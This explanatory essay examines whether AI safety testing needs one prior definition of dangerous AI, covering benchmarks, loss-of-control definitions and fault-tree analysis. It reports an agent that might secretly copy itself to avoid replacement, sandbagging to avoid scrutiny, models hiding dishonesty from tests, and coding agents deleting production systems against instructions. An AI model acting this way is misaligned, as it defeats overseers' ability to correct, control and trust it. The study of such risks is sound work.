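# Whether one definition of dangerous AI must come before benchmarks for it

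## What is the question, and where was it raised?

In AI safety testing, developers, academic groups and government institutes examine AI systems for their potential to cause harm, usually before release and sometimes after it. Most tests start from an already recognised danger, such as help with building a biological weapon or skill at breaking into computer networks. Some critics think testers should instead start by describing, in the abstract, an AI system that sustains itself, does harm and escapes human control, and then work back from that description to the parts worth testing. The dispute is partly about whether "dangerous AI" is one thing, and partly about whether anyone can measure something before defining it.

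### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the builders hold test items back from training, every system gets the same items, and a single score ranks the systems, often on a public leaderboard.

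"Evaluation" is a broader term than "benchmark". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for any systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. That includes benchmarks, but also experts spending a week trying to talk a system into misbehaving. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, treats automatically graded tests as one subset of a broad field. NIST, the US national standards institute, describes automated benchmark evaluations as one type of evaluation in its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

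A safety benchmark measures how much harm an AI system might do, which can increase as the system gets better at the tasks that ordinary benchmarks measure. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, a much older language model from the same company. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, and may be less safe for that reason, since GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon. A safety score therefore depends on a judgement about what counts as harm.

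A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives a scenario that can serve as one. An AI agent (a language model connected to software tools, so that it can act as well as write) works inside an AI company, with access to the company's email and files. It comes across a message saying that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow. It can write and run code, so it could secretly copy itself. A tester can check each of these steps: whether the agent can find the message, whether it can copy itself, and whether it does.

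Threat modelling and testing are separate tasks. Bengio and colleagues, quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, say that threat modelling is for finding vulnerabilities and capability evaluations are for assessing potentially dangerous behaviours. But a score means little to a reader who does not know the threat model behind it. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and found that familiar labels such as "safety score" often conceal different threat models, judges and ways of combining results.

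The copying scenario also shows the difference between capability and propensity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young roughly define a capability as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried. A system's propensities are its behavioural tendencies. A model that could teach somebody to make a bioweapon but would refuse to do so has the capability without the propensity.

A system's capabilities and its dispositions are both hard to infer from a test result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully, and a system can have the first without the second. Bengio and colleagues list sandbagging as one troubling way this can happen. A system that sandbags scores below its real ability on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny. Good behaviour on a test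 is ambiguous too. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), most benchmarks for agents run in simplified test environments, which makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one that lacked the power to do damage. Only 3 of the 40 core benchmarks in that survey evaluate underlying dispositions.

A tester can describe the copying scenario in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that in a real deployment, the news of the replacement would appear among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask the model what it would do. They argue that its answers to the tester are unlikely to represent how the agent would act in the office, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary and the matter is still open.

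Researchers have begun to measure propensities more formally. Standard statistical models of capability give each task a difficulty and each system an ability, and the chance of success rises with ability. Propensities do not fit that pattern, because a system can be too cautious for a task as well as too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore introduces a model in which a task has a lower and an upper bound, $[b_l, b_u]$, and a system does best when its propensity $\theta$ lies between them. The standard capability model is a special case. The follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), describes how to estimate $\theta$ by using different standing instructions to push the system along a scale from −3 to +3 and scoring its responses against the bounds. The first four propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism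 (giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge). Dangerousness is not among them. Like the proposal that provoked the dispute, this work addresses one trait at a time.

### Duan's case for safety benchmarks

Isabella Duan argued in *Race to the Top* (2022) that AI safety researchers should make benchmarks a high priority. She published it as a blog post on 3 December and also summarised it on two discussion forums. AI safety had few benchmarks, while most of machine learning had many. She thought good ones would let the field see which lines of research were making progress. They would also let researchers build careers on safety problems, especially Chinese researchers, because competition for high scores crosses borders more easily than policy arguments do. Auditors and regulators would have something to measure, instead of relying only on inspections of a company's procedures and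 their own discretion.

The title refers to her hope that companies would compete on safety as they already did on performance. Her precedent was a safety contest that Finnish construction employers ran with unannounced inspections. More than 70% of sites joined, and she cites an estimate that the contest prevents about 4,000 accidents and three deaths each year.

She defined "benchmark" loosely. When a forum reader asked for a definition, she replied under *Race to the Top* that a benchmark could be a static dataset, such as the image collection ImageNet, or even another model, such as CLIP, which researchers use to check how well a generated picture matches its text prompt. She mainly wanted laboratories to be able to compare themselves fairly on goals that the research community cares about.

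She did not expect enough benchmarks to appear by default. She guessed that the work would take about $30,000 and less than a year for a team of two or three, but money was a smaller obstacle than the shortage of clear concepts, technical skill, access to the models and enough standing in the field for others to adopt the result. Incentives also discouraged the work, because individual researchers gain more from competing on established problems than from inventing new ones. A company that cares only about prestige and revenue would prefer a sketchy benchmark, or none, to a good one that obliged it to spend more on safety. Governments, in her view, had better motives but lacked the expertise.

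Most of her worries were about what she called rotting, which happens when systems score so well on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, or when the problem it measures changes. Safety benchmarks might rot faster than others, because a system may be learning to hide what the tester is looking for. A naive honesty benchmark penalises only obvious dishonesty, so the models that pass are either honest or good at hiding their dishonesty. She also feared that work on truthfulness would make systems more capable in general, and that somebody could use an honesty benchmark to train a maximally dishonest model.

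Even so, she thought bad benchmarks were probably better than none. This was partly because researchers disagree about what makes an AI system unsafe, and a flawed benchmark at least makes that disagreement explicit, so people can argue about it.

A good part of her post concerns definitions. One of the jobs she set for safety researchers was to clarify traits such as "honesty" and "power-seekingness" that it might become important to measure. For honesty, she listed the questions that need answers: which notion of honesty applies to a model or to a claim, what it would mean for a model to know or believe something, and how honesty relates to truthfulness. In her account, researchers would clarify the concept first, then devise the tasks and the scoring.

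But she wanted this done trait by trait, and she distrusted the general word "safety." She advised builders almost never to use it in a benchmark's name, and gave Safety Gym and SafeLife as examples to avoid. "Robustness" or "honesty" would be a narrower claim. Later work by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young supports this advice. They warn that readers may misinterpret tests named after broad concepts like safety, ethics or trust. Their main example is TrustLLM, which its builders present as a comprehensive study of trustworthiness and which has over 500 citations. TrustLLM relies on questionnaire-style prompts, and its stated limitations include no general warning that the results may not carry over to agents.

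The shortage of benchmarks that Duan described is over, at least in number. Solanke covers 195 benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, and Yu and colleagues reviewed 210. There has been less progress toward Duan's hope that the field would converge on a few good ones. Solanke places only 7 of the 195 in the most popular tier, and concludes that researchers still lack a shared language of measurement and a principled way to choose among benchmarks. People who want a definition first could fairly cite this as support, although a shared language of measurement is a more modest goal than a shared definition of dangerous AI.

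### The objection

A commenter on the forum summary of the post, who said they had not kept up with the field for many years, objected that the benchmarks seemed to "itemize AI as if it will have known, concrete components". The commenter argued that we need a clear definition of bad AI before anyone can say which AI is not bad. To get one, they proposed to "compose in the abstract a runaway self sustaining AI" and work backwards, checking which pieces of it already exist. They wanted a short, clear statement of where the red line lies.

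The complaint still describes the field well. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and counted 170 that cover risks people had already understood and defined.

Somebody later asked whether the commenter had ever found such a statement. They had not. They compared the missing line with the quantity of fissile material that suffices for a weapon, and then offered a sketch of their own. A dangerous AI system would combine these properties:

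- it can replicate, sustain or improve itself;
- it can elude human control;
- it can do harm.

The commenter wrote that none of these criteria is sufficient alone, but taken together, "I think we could all agree we have a problem". People could then rank AI systems by the criteria instead of by how smart they are.

This is a good point. If the danger lies in a combination of traits, a long table of separate scores may alarm or reassure people without showing whether any single system has all those traits, and the trait-by-trait approach doesn't require anyone to check.

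All three properties in the sketch, though, concern what a system is capable of. A system that could do all of it but reliably never did would fit the description, and many people would hesitate to call that system bad. The sketch leaves out the system's tendencies, which Bengio and colleagues cover by defining misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They separately define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That event depends on the system's surroundings as well as on the system. "Bad AI" could refer to the capability, the tendency or the event, and a test for one is a poor test for the others.

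The commenter then made two concessions. Another reader had pointed them to a post that sorts the ways AI might take over, and they welcomed it as a very similar attempt. They then added that plenty of existing systems already replicate themselves, do harm and behave intelligently, so that it is "entirely a question of degrees". They now wanted a visual ranking of all systems. This is a larger retreat than it looks, because developers can't use a ranking to decide when to stop, as they could with a red line. They can only see who is ahead. Turning the ranking into a red line means choosing a level for each of the three properties, and the properties themselves don't determine what that level should be.

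The other concession concerned the word "system". The commenter asked whether a hostile government is a system, given that it is fairly intelligent and reproduces itself. Testers face a practical version of this question. The same language model can be harmless in a chat window but much less so when software gives it an email account and permission to run code. The verdict can depend on whether the test covers the model, the agent around it or a group of agents working together, so a definition that doesn't specify which leaves the verdict unsettled.

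The same troubles appear in a more recent forum post, *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, which describes an argument over whether AI had already crossed a red line on self-replication. The argument quickly turned to what should count and which definition applied, and people stopped discussing what anyone ought to do about it.

### Four claims in one

The commenter's proposal runs together four claims that can stand or fall separately:

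1. Testers need a definition of dangerous AI.
2. There must be only one such definition, covering all the dangers.
3. It must come before the tests.
4. Every test must derive from it, by working back from the whole to its parts.

Duan came close to accepting the need for definitions and rejecting everything else. She agreed that a tester needs a clear concept of any one trait before testing for it. But she did not ask for a single concept above all the traits, so her scheme had nothing from which every test could be derived. She also did not think the order was permanent. She wrote that as the technology develops, people notice new sides of a problem and want to change both how they define it and how they measure it. Testing then influences the definition.

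The other claims can also be true independently of each other. A regulator might settle on a single official definition, but only after a decade of testing. A laboratory might write its definition first and still keep some tests unrelated to it, in case it has defined the wrong thing.

That last case shows how strict it is to require that every test be derived from the definition. Anything the definition omits would go untested, and no test result would reveal the omission. The commenter could reply that a list has omissions too, and that compiling one from past worries provides no method for finding them. Working backwards from a whole system at least provides a method, though how well it works depends on whether anyone can describe the whole system well enough to break it into parts.

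## What would a single definition of dangerous AI say?

Several people have tried to describe a dangerous AI system as a whole, and they disagree about what makes it dangerous. The commenter sketches a system that replicates itself, escapes control and causes harm, but doesn't mention intelligence or goals or say how much harm it must cause. Other writers have kept one or two of these three properties and added their own conditions.

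### The candidates

Karl von Wendt proposed in 2022 to call an AI uncontrollable if it can circumvent or counter nearly all the measures people take to correct its decisions or restrict its influence. He described this as a game in which the AI plans how to reach some state of the world, people who want a different state try to correct it or switch it off, and the AI wins if it reaches its state anyway. It needs only the skills that the contest calls for and doesn't have to be cleverer than people at everything. He suspected that manipulating people would help it more than handling tools. He also stressed "strategic awareness", meaning that the system recognises itself as part of its own plan, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal.

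This definition does not include harm. Von Wendt argued separately that harm would follow, because it is difficult to give an AI a goal that includes everything people care about. Separating the two is sensible, because someone can agree that a system is uncontrollable and still doubt that it would do harm. Under the three-property sketch, anyone who doubts the harm has to deny that the system is dangerous AI.

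In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Such a system doesn't have to escape anyone's control. Bengio thought the fastest way to get one would be for someone to build it deliberately and give it the goal of destroying humanity, in which case it would be doing what its owner wants.

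The word "could" makes the definition broad. Bengio argued that a superintelligent, goal-directed AI is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming people, and he thought nobody yet knew how to provide that guarantee. Every such system would therefore count, including any that would never hurt anybody. He anticipated this objection and replied that even a slight mismatch between an AI's goals and human needs could have large effects if the AI were much more powerful than people. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means the definition hardly separates one superintelligent system from another.

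*On Defining “Killer AI”* (Summers and Coronado, 2023), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives a definition that doesn't mention control. A killer AI is a system that uses AI techniques and, "either by design or by circumstance", directly leads to physical harm or death. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian qualifies, and so does one that somebody uses to deliver a bomb. Most of the brief is about the word "directly", since software can't injure anyone without some other mechanism. Summers and Coronado count "reactions", the steps between the software's output and the harm that need a separate decision by someone. A chemical weapon takes two, because somebody has to synthesise it and somebody has to deploy it. The software is directly responsible if the number of reactions is below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the harm, from injuries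 to a few people up to the deaths of many.

The paper gives no number for the threshold, which a panel of developers, academics and legislators would set case by case. Its rule counts steps that depend on one another separately, but the paper treats the whole synthesis of a weapon as one step, even though a chemist must have the ingredients before mixing them. Applying the rule more strictly would give a higher count, and the software might then not count as dangerous.

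Relying on physical harm alone also gives odd results. A system that made one fatal driving error would be a killer AI, but one that seized control of a country's banks without injuring anyone would not. *Risk of What?* (2025) argues for widening the traditional engineering idea of safety, which concerns physical harm to people, property and the environment, to include non-physical harms from AI. It cautions against widening the idea further to systemic harms, so not every bad outcome that AI contributes to would count.

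The *International AI Safety Report* defines an event, loss of control, rather than a type of system. Its 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this wording left unclear whether the definition covered a disaster that people could reverse, but only with great difficulty and at great expense. In the 2026 chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This wording covers such a disaster, although they don't specify what counts as "extremely costly".

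They also name three factors the event would require. AI systems would need capabilities that can undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them access and opportunity. Von Wendt disagreed about deployment. He argued that an AI that would be dangerous with access to the outside world is dangerous without it, just as dynamite is dangerous with no match nearby, because somebody may later connect the AI by accident or on purpose. His view seems safer for tests before release, since testers rarely know everywhere a model will end up.

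Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and to achieve them reliably. This differs from having control over an AI. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry however good the harvest. Similarly, people might restrain every AI system and still not get what they need.

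In their account, being in control has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and to change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the authors call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

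People can lose control when any of these fails, and an AI can cause the failure through disruption alone, without gaining control itself. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause such a loss, and that loss of control, as they define it, has been possible for a long time. They define what people stand to lose more carefully than the others do. But almost any technology can take some control away from somebody, so their definition does little to identify a dangerous system. They offer it mainly as a way to trace how things go wrong.

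### Apollo Research's review

Stix and colleagues looked for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could act on, but did not find one. They compared definitions from research papers, policy reports and draft legislation, and checked whether they could borrow one from another field. Car safety regulators use the phrase for a vehicle leaving the driver's intended path, cybersecurity officials use it for unauthorised access to personal data, and nuclear regulators use it for missing radioactive material, among other things.

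Definitions of dangerous AI differ on how capable the AI must be. Some authors expect loss of control once AI is more intelligent than people, and others refer explicitly to superintelligence, but Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The definitions also differ on whether people lose control or oversight, and on whether they can recover it. The 2025 International Report implies that there is no clear way to regain control, while the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers refers only to losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

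Because of this difference about recovery, the two definitions disagree about whether loss of control has already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct the system, so this was a loss of control on a literal reading of the EU wording, but not on the International Report's wording, because regaining control is simple in such cases. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such mishaps. Even so, the two definitions give opposite answers as written, although both came out of long consultations with experts.

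The Apollo team found no agreement among definitions, so they turned to scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that at least one of four prominent definitions could reasonably cover. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The rest included engineered pandemics, damage to critical infrastructure and a large-scale war.

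They then proposed to sort events by severity, which is how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave them three degrees:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
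- **Strict loss of control:** maximally severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

In practice they measured both severity and persistence in money. If a scenario costs $c$ dollars, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10} c}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

so an outcome costing 550 trillion dollars, the top of their scale, scores 100. Deviation ends at about 1.4 billion dollars, or a score of 62. They took that figure from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted it for inflation. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about 30 billion dollars and so scores 71. Since nothing in their sample was cheap enough to be a deviation, they inferred that researchers don't use "loss of control" for the mishaps of today's systems.

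That inference is weaker than it looks. Stix and colleagues selected works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about the future of AI have little reason to describe accidents that do little damage. They also left out gradual human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. The scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately from severity, so they gave each scenario the same score for both. Their categories have no obvious place for an AI system that is highly persistent but not at all severe, such as one that nobody could ever remove from the internet but that did very little there.

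Researchers have not agreed on a definition since the review. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from 2020, under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The study covers only systems that seek power, although the definition would also include one that is merely unpredictable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as models departing from their authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent bad outcomes. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that there is still no general agreement and mentions another new definition, based on misalignment, corrigibility (roughly, whether a system accepts correction) and empowerment.

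According to Uuk and colleagues, a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend is under their control, but developers can also keep control of a misaligned system if their safeguards are good enough. Misalignment therefore would not work as a definition of lost control, though it might seem a simpler way to define dangerous AI.

### Four hard cases

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. A harmful one replicates, evades the people trying to remove it and does damage, so it has all three of the commenter's properties, yet it may contain no AI. Adding "an AI system" to the definition would exclude it, but then somebody would have to define AI, and would still have to explain why an AI with these properties is worse than a worm.

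A better way to improve the definition is to require planning, as von Wendt did. An ordinary worm follows a fixed routine, so once people understand the routine, they can write a fix that works on every copy. A system that plans can change its methods in response to the fix. But testers would then have to measure how well a system plans, and the commenter had wanted to rank systems without asking how smart they are. One could also consistently accept that the worm meets the definition and call it a definition of dangerous software. But then people crossed the red line decades ago, so it can't serve as a warning about AI.

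Summers and Coronado describe an experiment in which a researcher set a drug-discovery AI system to look for toxic compounds instead. It generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. The system did what the researcher asked and did not copy itself. It has only one of the three properties, so it would not count as dangerous under the sketched definition, but most people would want a safety test to catch it.

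Replacing "and" with "or" in the sketch would make it cover a terrorist's model that prints a list of chemicals, but it would also cover every car and every worm. Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI covers an autonomous agent that obeys a murderous owner, but not the terrorist's model, which isn't autonomous. One could also read "human control" as control by society at large, which the terrorist's model does escape. The definition would then depend on whose control is legitimate, and no test of a model can settle that. The word "anyone's" in the International Report's definition rules out this reading, because a model that obeys a terrorist is under someone's control.

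Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use as a separate class of risk. The sketched definition should probably also be limited to loss of control, with another definition for misuse. But then no single definition would cover all the dangers.

**A gradual handover that nobody resists.** Suppose a government lets AI systems make more and more of its decisions because the systems do it well, until its officials no longer understand the work well enough to take it back. No system has copied itself or evaded anyone. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes the early stages of such a handover. As an agent proves useful, its operators review its work less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually give it authority without intending to.

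Experts disagree about whether passively ceding control to AI counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control and set it aside in a footnote, and Uuk and colleagues also exclude it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it in its definition. Gruetzemacher quotes the International Report's definition word for word and then counts gradual disempowerment as "accidental" loss of control. People who share the same definition still classify this case differently, which is a reason to doubt that a single definition would end the disagreement.

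The definition could cover the handover by replacing "capable of eluding human control" with "operates without effective human control", but this would make testing harder. A tester can examine in a laboratory whether a system can evade its overseers. Whether people have effective control also depends on the people, so the same model might be safe in one office and dangerous in the next. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detecting these cases means monitoring how humans responded to the agent, which no benchmark of the agent alone can do. The new wording would also cover harmless delegation. Hardly anybody checks a pocket calculator, and nobody thinks of this as losing control. The definition could exclude cases like this, where people could take the decisions back if they wanted to, but testers would then have to find out whether a whole organisation could still do work that it has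 stopped doing.

The commenter raised the example of a hostile government, which sustains itself, does harm and eludes the control of its enemies. Restricting the definition to software excludes governments, which matters little because benchmarks for AI would not be run on them.

The case of a hostile state is still useful. Its own rulers control it, so whether it eludes "human control" depends on which humans one means. The weapon case had the same ambiguity. Chin and colleagues make the general point that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Restricting the definition to software doesn't remove the problem, because two governments could still disagree about whether a military AI that one of them owns is under control.

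There are also mixed cases. Bengio compares corporations to artificial intelligences whose parts are people. Society wants corporations to provide useful goods and services but gives them the measurable goal of making a profit within the law, and they then exploit loopholes and lobby to change the law. A company that handed most of its decisions to software would be only partly an AI system. Under a definition limited to software, testers would examine the company's models one by one and might find nothing wrong with any of them.

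### A boundary or a scale?

Stix and colleagues argue that without a usable definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over events that fall short of it, and the public may then see the whole subject as remote and speculative. Officials may also fail to recognise an early warning of actual loss of control. The confusion has practical effects because developers already have legal duties that refer to loss of control.

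This is a strong argument for agreeing on terms, but a single boundary can't fully solve both problems. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned a routine bug fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, and the service was down for 13 hours. A boundary high enough to exclude this incident would reduce false alarms, but Stix and colleagues themselves suggest that some small deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. If the boundary were low enough to include it, the same term would cover both a cloud service outage and human extinction.

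A definition with degrees avoids this choice. People can record the outage as a deviation and take it seriously as a possible warning without calling it a catastrophe. Degrees also fit how many researchers expect control to be lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, and uses a scale that rises to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large.

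Degrees are most useful when each one calls for a different response. Gruetzemacher separates the two cases in the International Report's definition. If regaining control would be impossible, a plan for responding is pointless, and governments should spend beforehand on making that situation less likely. If it would be extremely costly, they need a plan suited to the cause. An AI that deliberately works against people calls for escalating measures, up to cutting off power or networks. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically, like trading halts on a stock exchange.

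Someone who wants a definition first can correctly reply that a scale also needs one, because people have to know what it measures. Cost, difficulty of recovery and loss of oversight are different quantities and can rank the same events differently.

Severity and persistence also describe an event, but a tester has to judge a system before any event occurs. To place a system on Apollo's scale, a tester would need to know which capabilities lead to which degree of loss. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities and propensities a loss requires, which smaller abilities make them up, or at what levels they become dangerous. They therefore set capabilities aside and gave practical advice about things people can restrict now: where an AI system works, what resources it can reach, and what it is allowed to do with them.

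## How are tests derived from a definition?

The commenter wanted to describe a dangerous system as a whole and work backwards to its pieces. Safety engineers do this with fault tree analysis. An engineer names one unwanted outcome, asks what would be enough to cause it, and then asks the same about each cause until reaching events simple enough to check. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the method in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile.

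Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) give a reason for working in this direction in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a guide for the US nuclear regulator. They argue that people should decide what information a decision needs before they collect any. Their example is a well-funded Professor Jones, who follows one fascinating question to another and ends up far from anything the decision requires. When the deadline comes, the essential facts are missing, although the effort spent would have been enough to find them. Someone who wants a definition first could make the same criticism of the 195 safety benchmarks that Solanke catalogued.

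Vesely and colleagues also think it futile to analyse something that nobody can clearly identify. They contrast Dante's division of the Inferno into levels with an engineer's analysis of a house's plumbing, which they consider more useful. So the method will help only if dangerous AI turns out to be something people can clearly identify, like plumbing.

### A worked example

The top event of a fault tree is the unwanted outcome at its head. Below it, "gates" show how causes combine. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one event below it happens.

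The commenter's sketch makes a convenient top event. A dangerous system sustains itself ($S$), eludes human control ($U$) and does harm ($H$), and it needs all three. Suppose that an analyst breaks these down into seven basic events:

- $a$: the system can copy itself onto computers that its developers don't run;
- $b$: it can earn enough money to rent computing power;
- $c$: it can take computing power by breaking into other people's machines;
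- $d$: it can defeat attempts to switch it off;
- $e$: people choose not to switch it off;
- $f$: it can disrupt infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- $g$: it can talk people into doing harm on its behalf.

The analyst joins them like this:

$$\text{Danger} = S \text{ AND } U \text{ AND } H$$

$$S = a \text{ AND } (b \text{ OR } c), \qquad U = d \text{ OR } e, \qquad H = f \text{ OR } g$$

These are only illustrations, and a real tree would be far larger.

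The analyst can now ask which combinations of events are enough for danger. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page from a software company's manual, defines a cut set as a set of basic events that brings about the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event would stop it from doing so. Another page of the manual, PTC's *MOCUS*, describes a way to find the minimal cut sets from the top down. The analyst starts with a list containing only the top event. At an AND gate, the analyst puts all the inputs on the same list. At an OR gate, the analyst splits the list into copies, one for each input.

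Here the first list is $\{S, U, H\}$. Replacing $S$ gives two lists, $\{a, b, U, H\}$ and $\{a, c, U, H\}$, because computing power can come from earnings or from break-ins. The two ways of eluding control double the number to four, and the two ways of doing harm double it again. The tree therefore has eight minimal cut sets:

$$\{a,b,d,f\},\ \{a,b,d,g\},\ \{a,b,e,f\},\ \{a,b,e,g\},$$
$$\{a,c,d,f\},\ \{a,c,d,g\},\ \{a,c,e,f\},\ \{a,c,e,g\}$$

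To rule the outcome out, an analyst needs the minimal path sets, which are the smallest sets of events whose absence makes the top event impossible. The analyst finds them by turning every event into its opposite and swapping the AND and OR gates. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, call the result a success tree and point out that the unwanted event will not occur if the tree's conditions can be assured. The original fault tree has four minimal path sets, $\{a\}$, $\{b,c\}$, $\{d,e\}$ and $\{f,g\}$.

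Since $\{a\}$ is a path set with one member, a tester who could show that the system is unable to copy itself would need no other test to conclude that it isn't dangerous by this definition. A table of seven separate scores doesn't allow this, because it doesn't show how the properties combine. Ranking systems by how many of the properties they have may even put them in the wrong order. A system with only $a$, $b$, $d$ and $f$ is dangerous, while one with all six properties other than $a$ is not. Of the 128 possible combinations of properties, 27 are dangerous, and the number of properties present often doesn't reveal whether a combination is one of them.

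The best argument for defining dangerous AI first is that the tree shows which combinations of properties are dangerous and which property, if missing, would prevent the danger.

One of the seven events is a human choice rather than a capability of the system. People may choose not to switch a system off ($e$), however weakly it can resist them. Fault trees can include this event, since Stamatelatos and colleagues count human errors among the events that belong in one, but no benchmark of a model will measure it. To rule out danger by way of the path set $\{d,e\}$, a tester would have to show both that the system can't resist shutdown and that its owners would go through with it, perhaps by holding drills or examining what they would lose in a shutdown. Working backwards from a definition can therefore lead to questions that benchmarks can't answer, and these matter most in cases like the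 gradual handover that nobody resists.

In the tree, every event must also be either present or absent. The commenter concluded that danger is a matter of degree, and the same problem arises for each basic event. For example, a system that earns ten dollars a day can pay for some computing power, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough for $b$.

### Starting from the parts instead

Engineers also work in the opposite direction. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's components and the ways each one can fail, then ask how each failure would affect the whole system. Vesely and colleagues write that engineers use methods like FMEA to find which failed states are possible, and a fault tree to find how a given state can come about. The list approach to AI testing resembles FMEA in that it starts from particular items rather than an overall outcome, but its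 items are mostly known dangers rather than components.

An example in the 1981 handbook shows what each direction can miss. Two amplifiers work side by side, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail independently, the chance of system failure is one in a million. Someone working down from the top event could easily draw an AND gate and stop.

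FMEA gives a higher estimate. When an amplifier fails, it fails "open" 90% of the time, and the other amplifier carries on alone. But 5% of failures are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier takes down the whole system. Shorts alone put the chance of losing the system at about one in 10,000, a hundred times the first estimate. Going through the parts one by one showed that the AND gate was wrong, because the system can fail when only one amplifier does.

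FMEA has the reverse weakness, because it considers failures one at a time. It would class an open amplifier as non-critical, although the system fails if two amplifiers are open. Vesely and colleagues describe a technique for checking pairs of failures, but consider it feasible only for fairly simple systems. They also say that for many systems, probably the vast majority, a fault tree isn't worth the expense and methods that start from the parts are enough.

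Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an estimate early in the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back that it put NASA off such calculations. The agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986, after which it took up fault trees again. Stamatelatos and colleagues credit fault trees and related methods with finding weaknesses that some of the best engineers had missed. They single out disasters that arise when several common, nearly harmless events occur together, which they say often threaten safety more than rare single mishaps do. The commenter was worried about such dangers from combinations of harmless-looking parts. However, Stamatelatos and colleagues were promoting the method, and their history doesn't show that a fault tree would have saved Challenger.

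### The route that nobody thought of

Suppose that the analyst has overlooked something. The system can't copy itself, but a thief could copy it from the developer's servers, or the developer could publish it for anyone to download. Call this event $h$. The correct formula for self-sustaining is then

$$S = (a \text{ OR } h) \text{ AND } (b \text{ OR } c)$$

The number of minimal cut sets doubles to sixteen, and $\{a\}$ is no longer a path set, so the tester would have to rule out both $a$ and $h$. The earlier conclusion that the system was safe was wrong, even though every test result was accurate.

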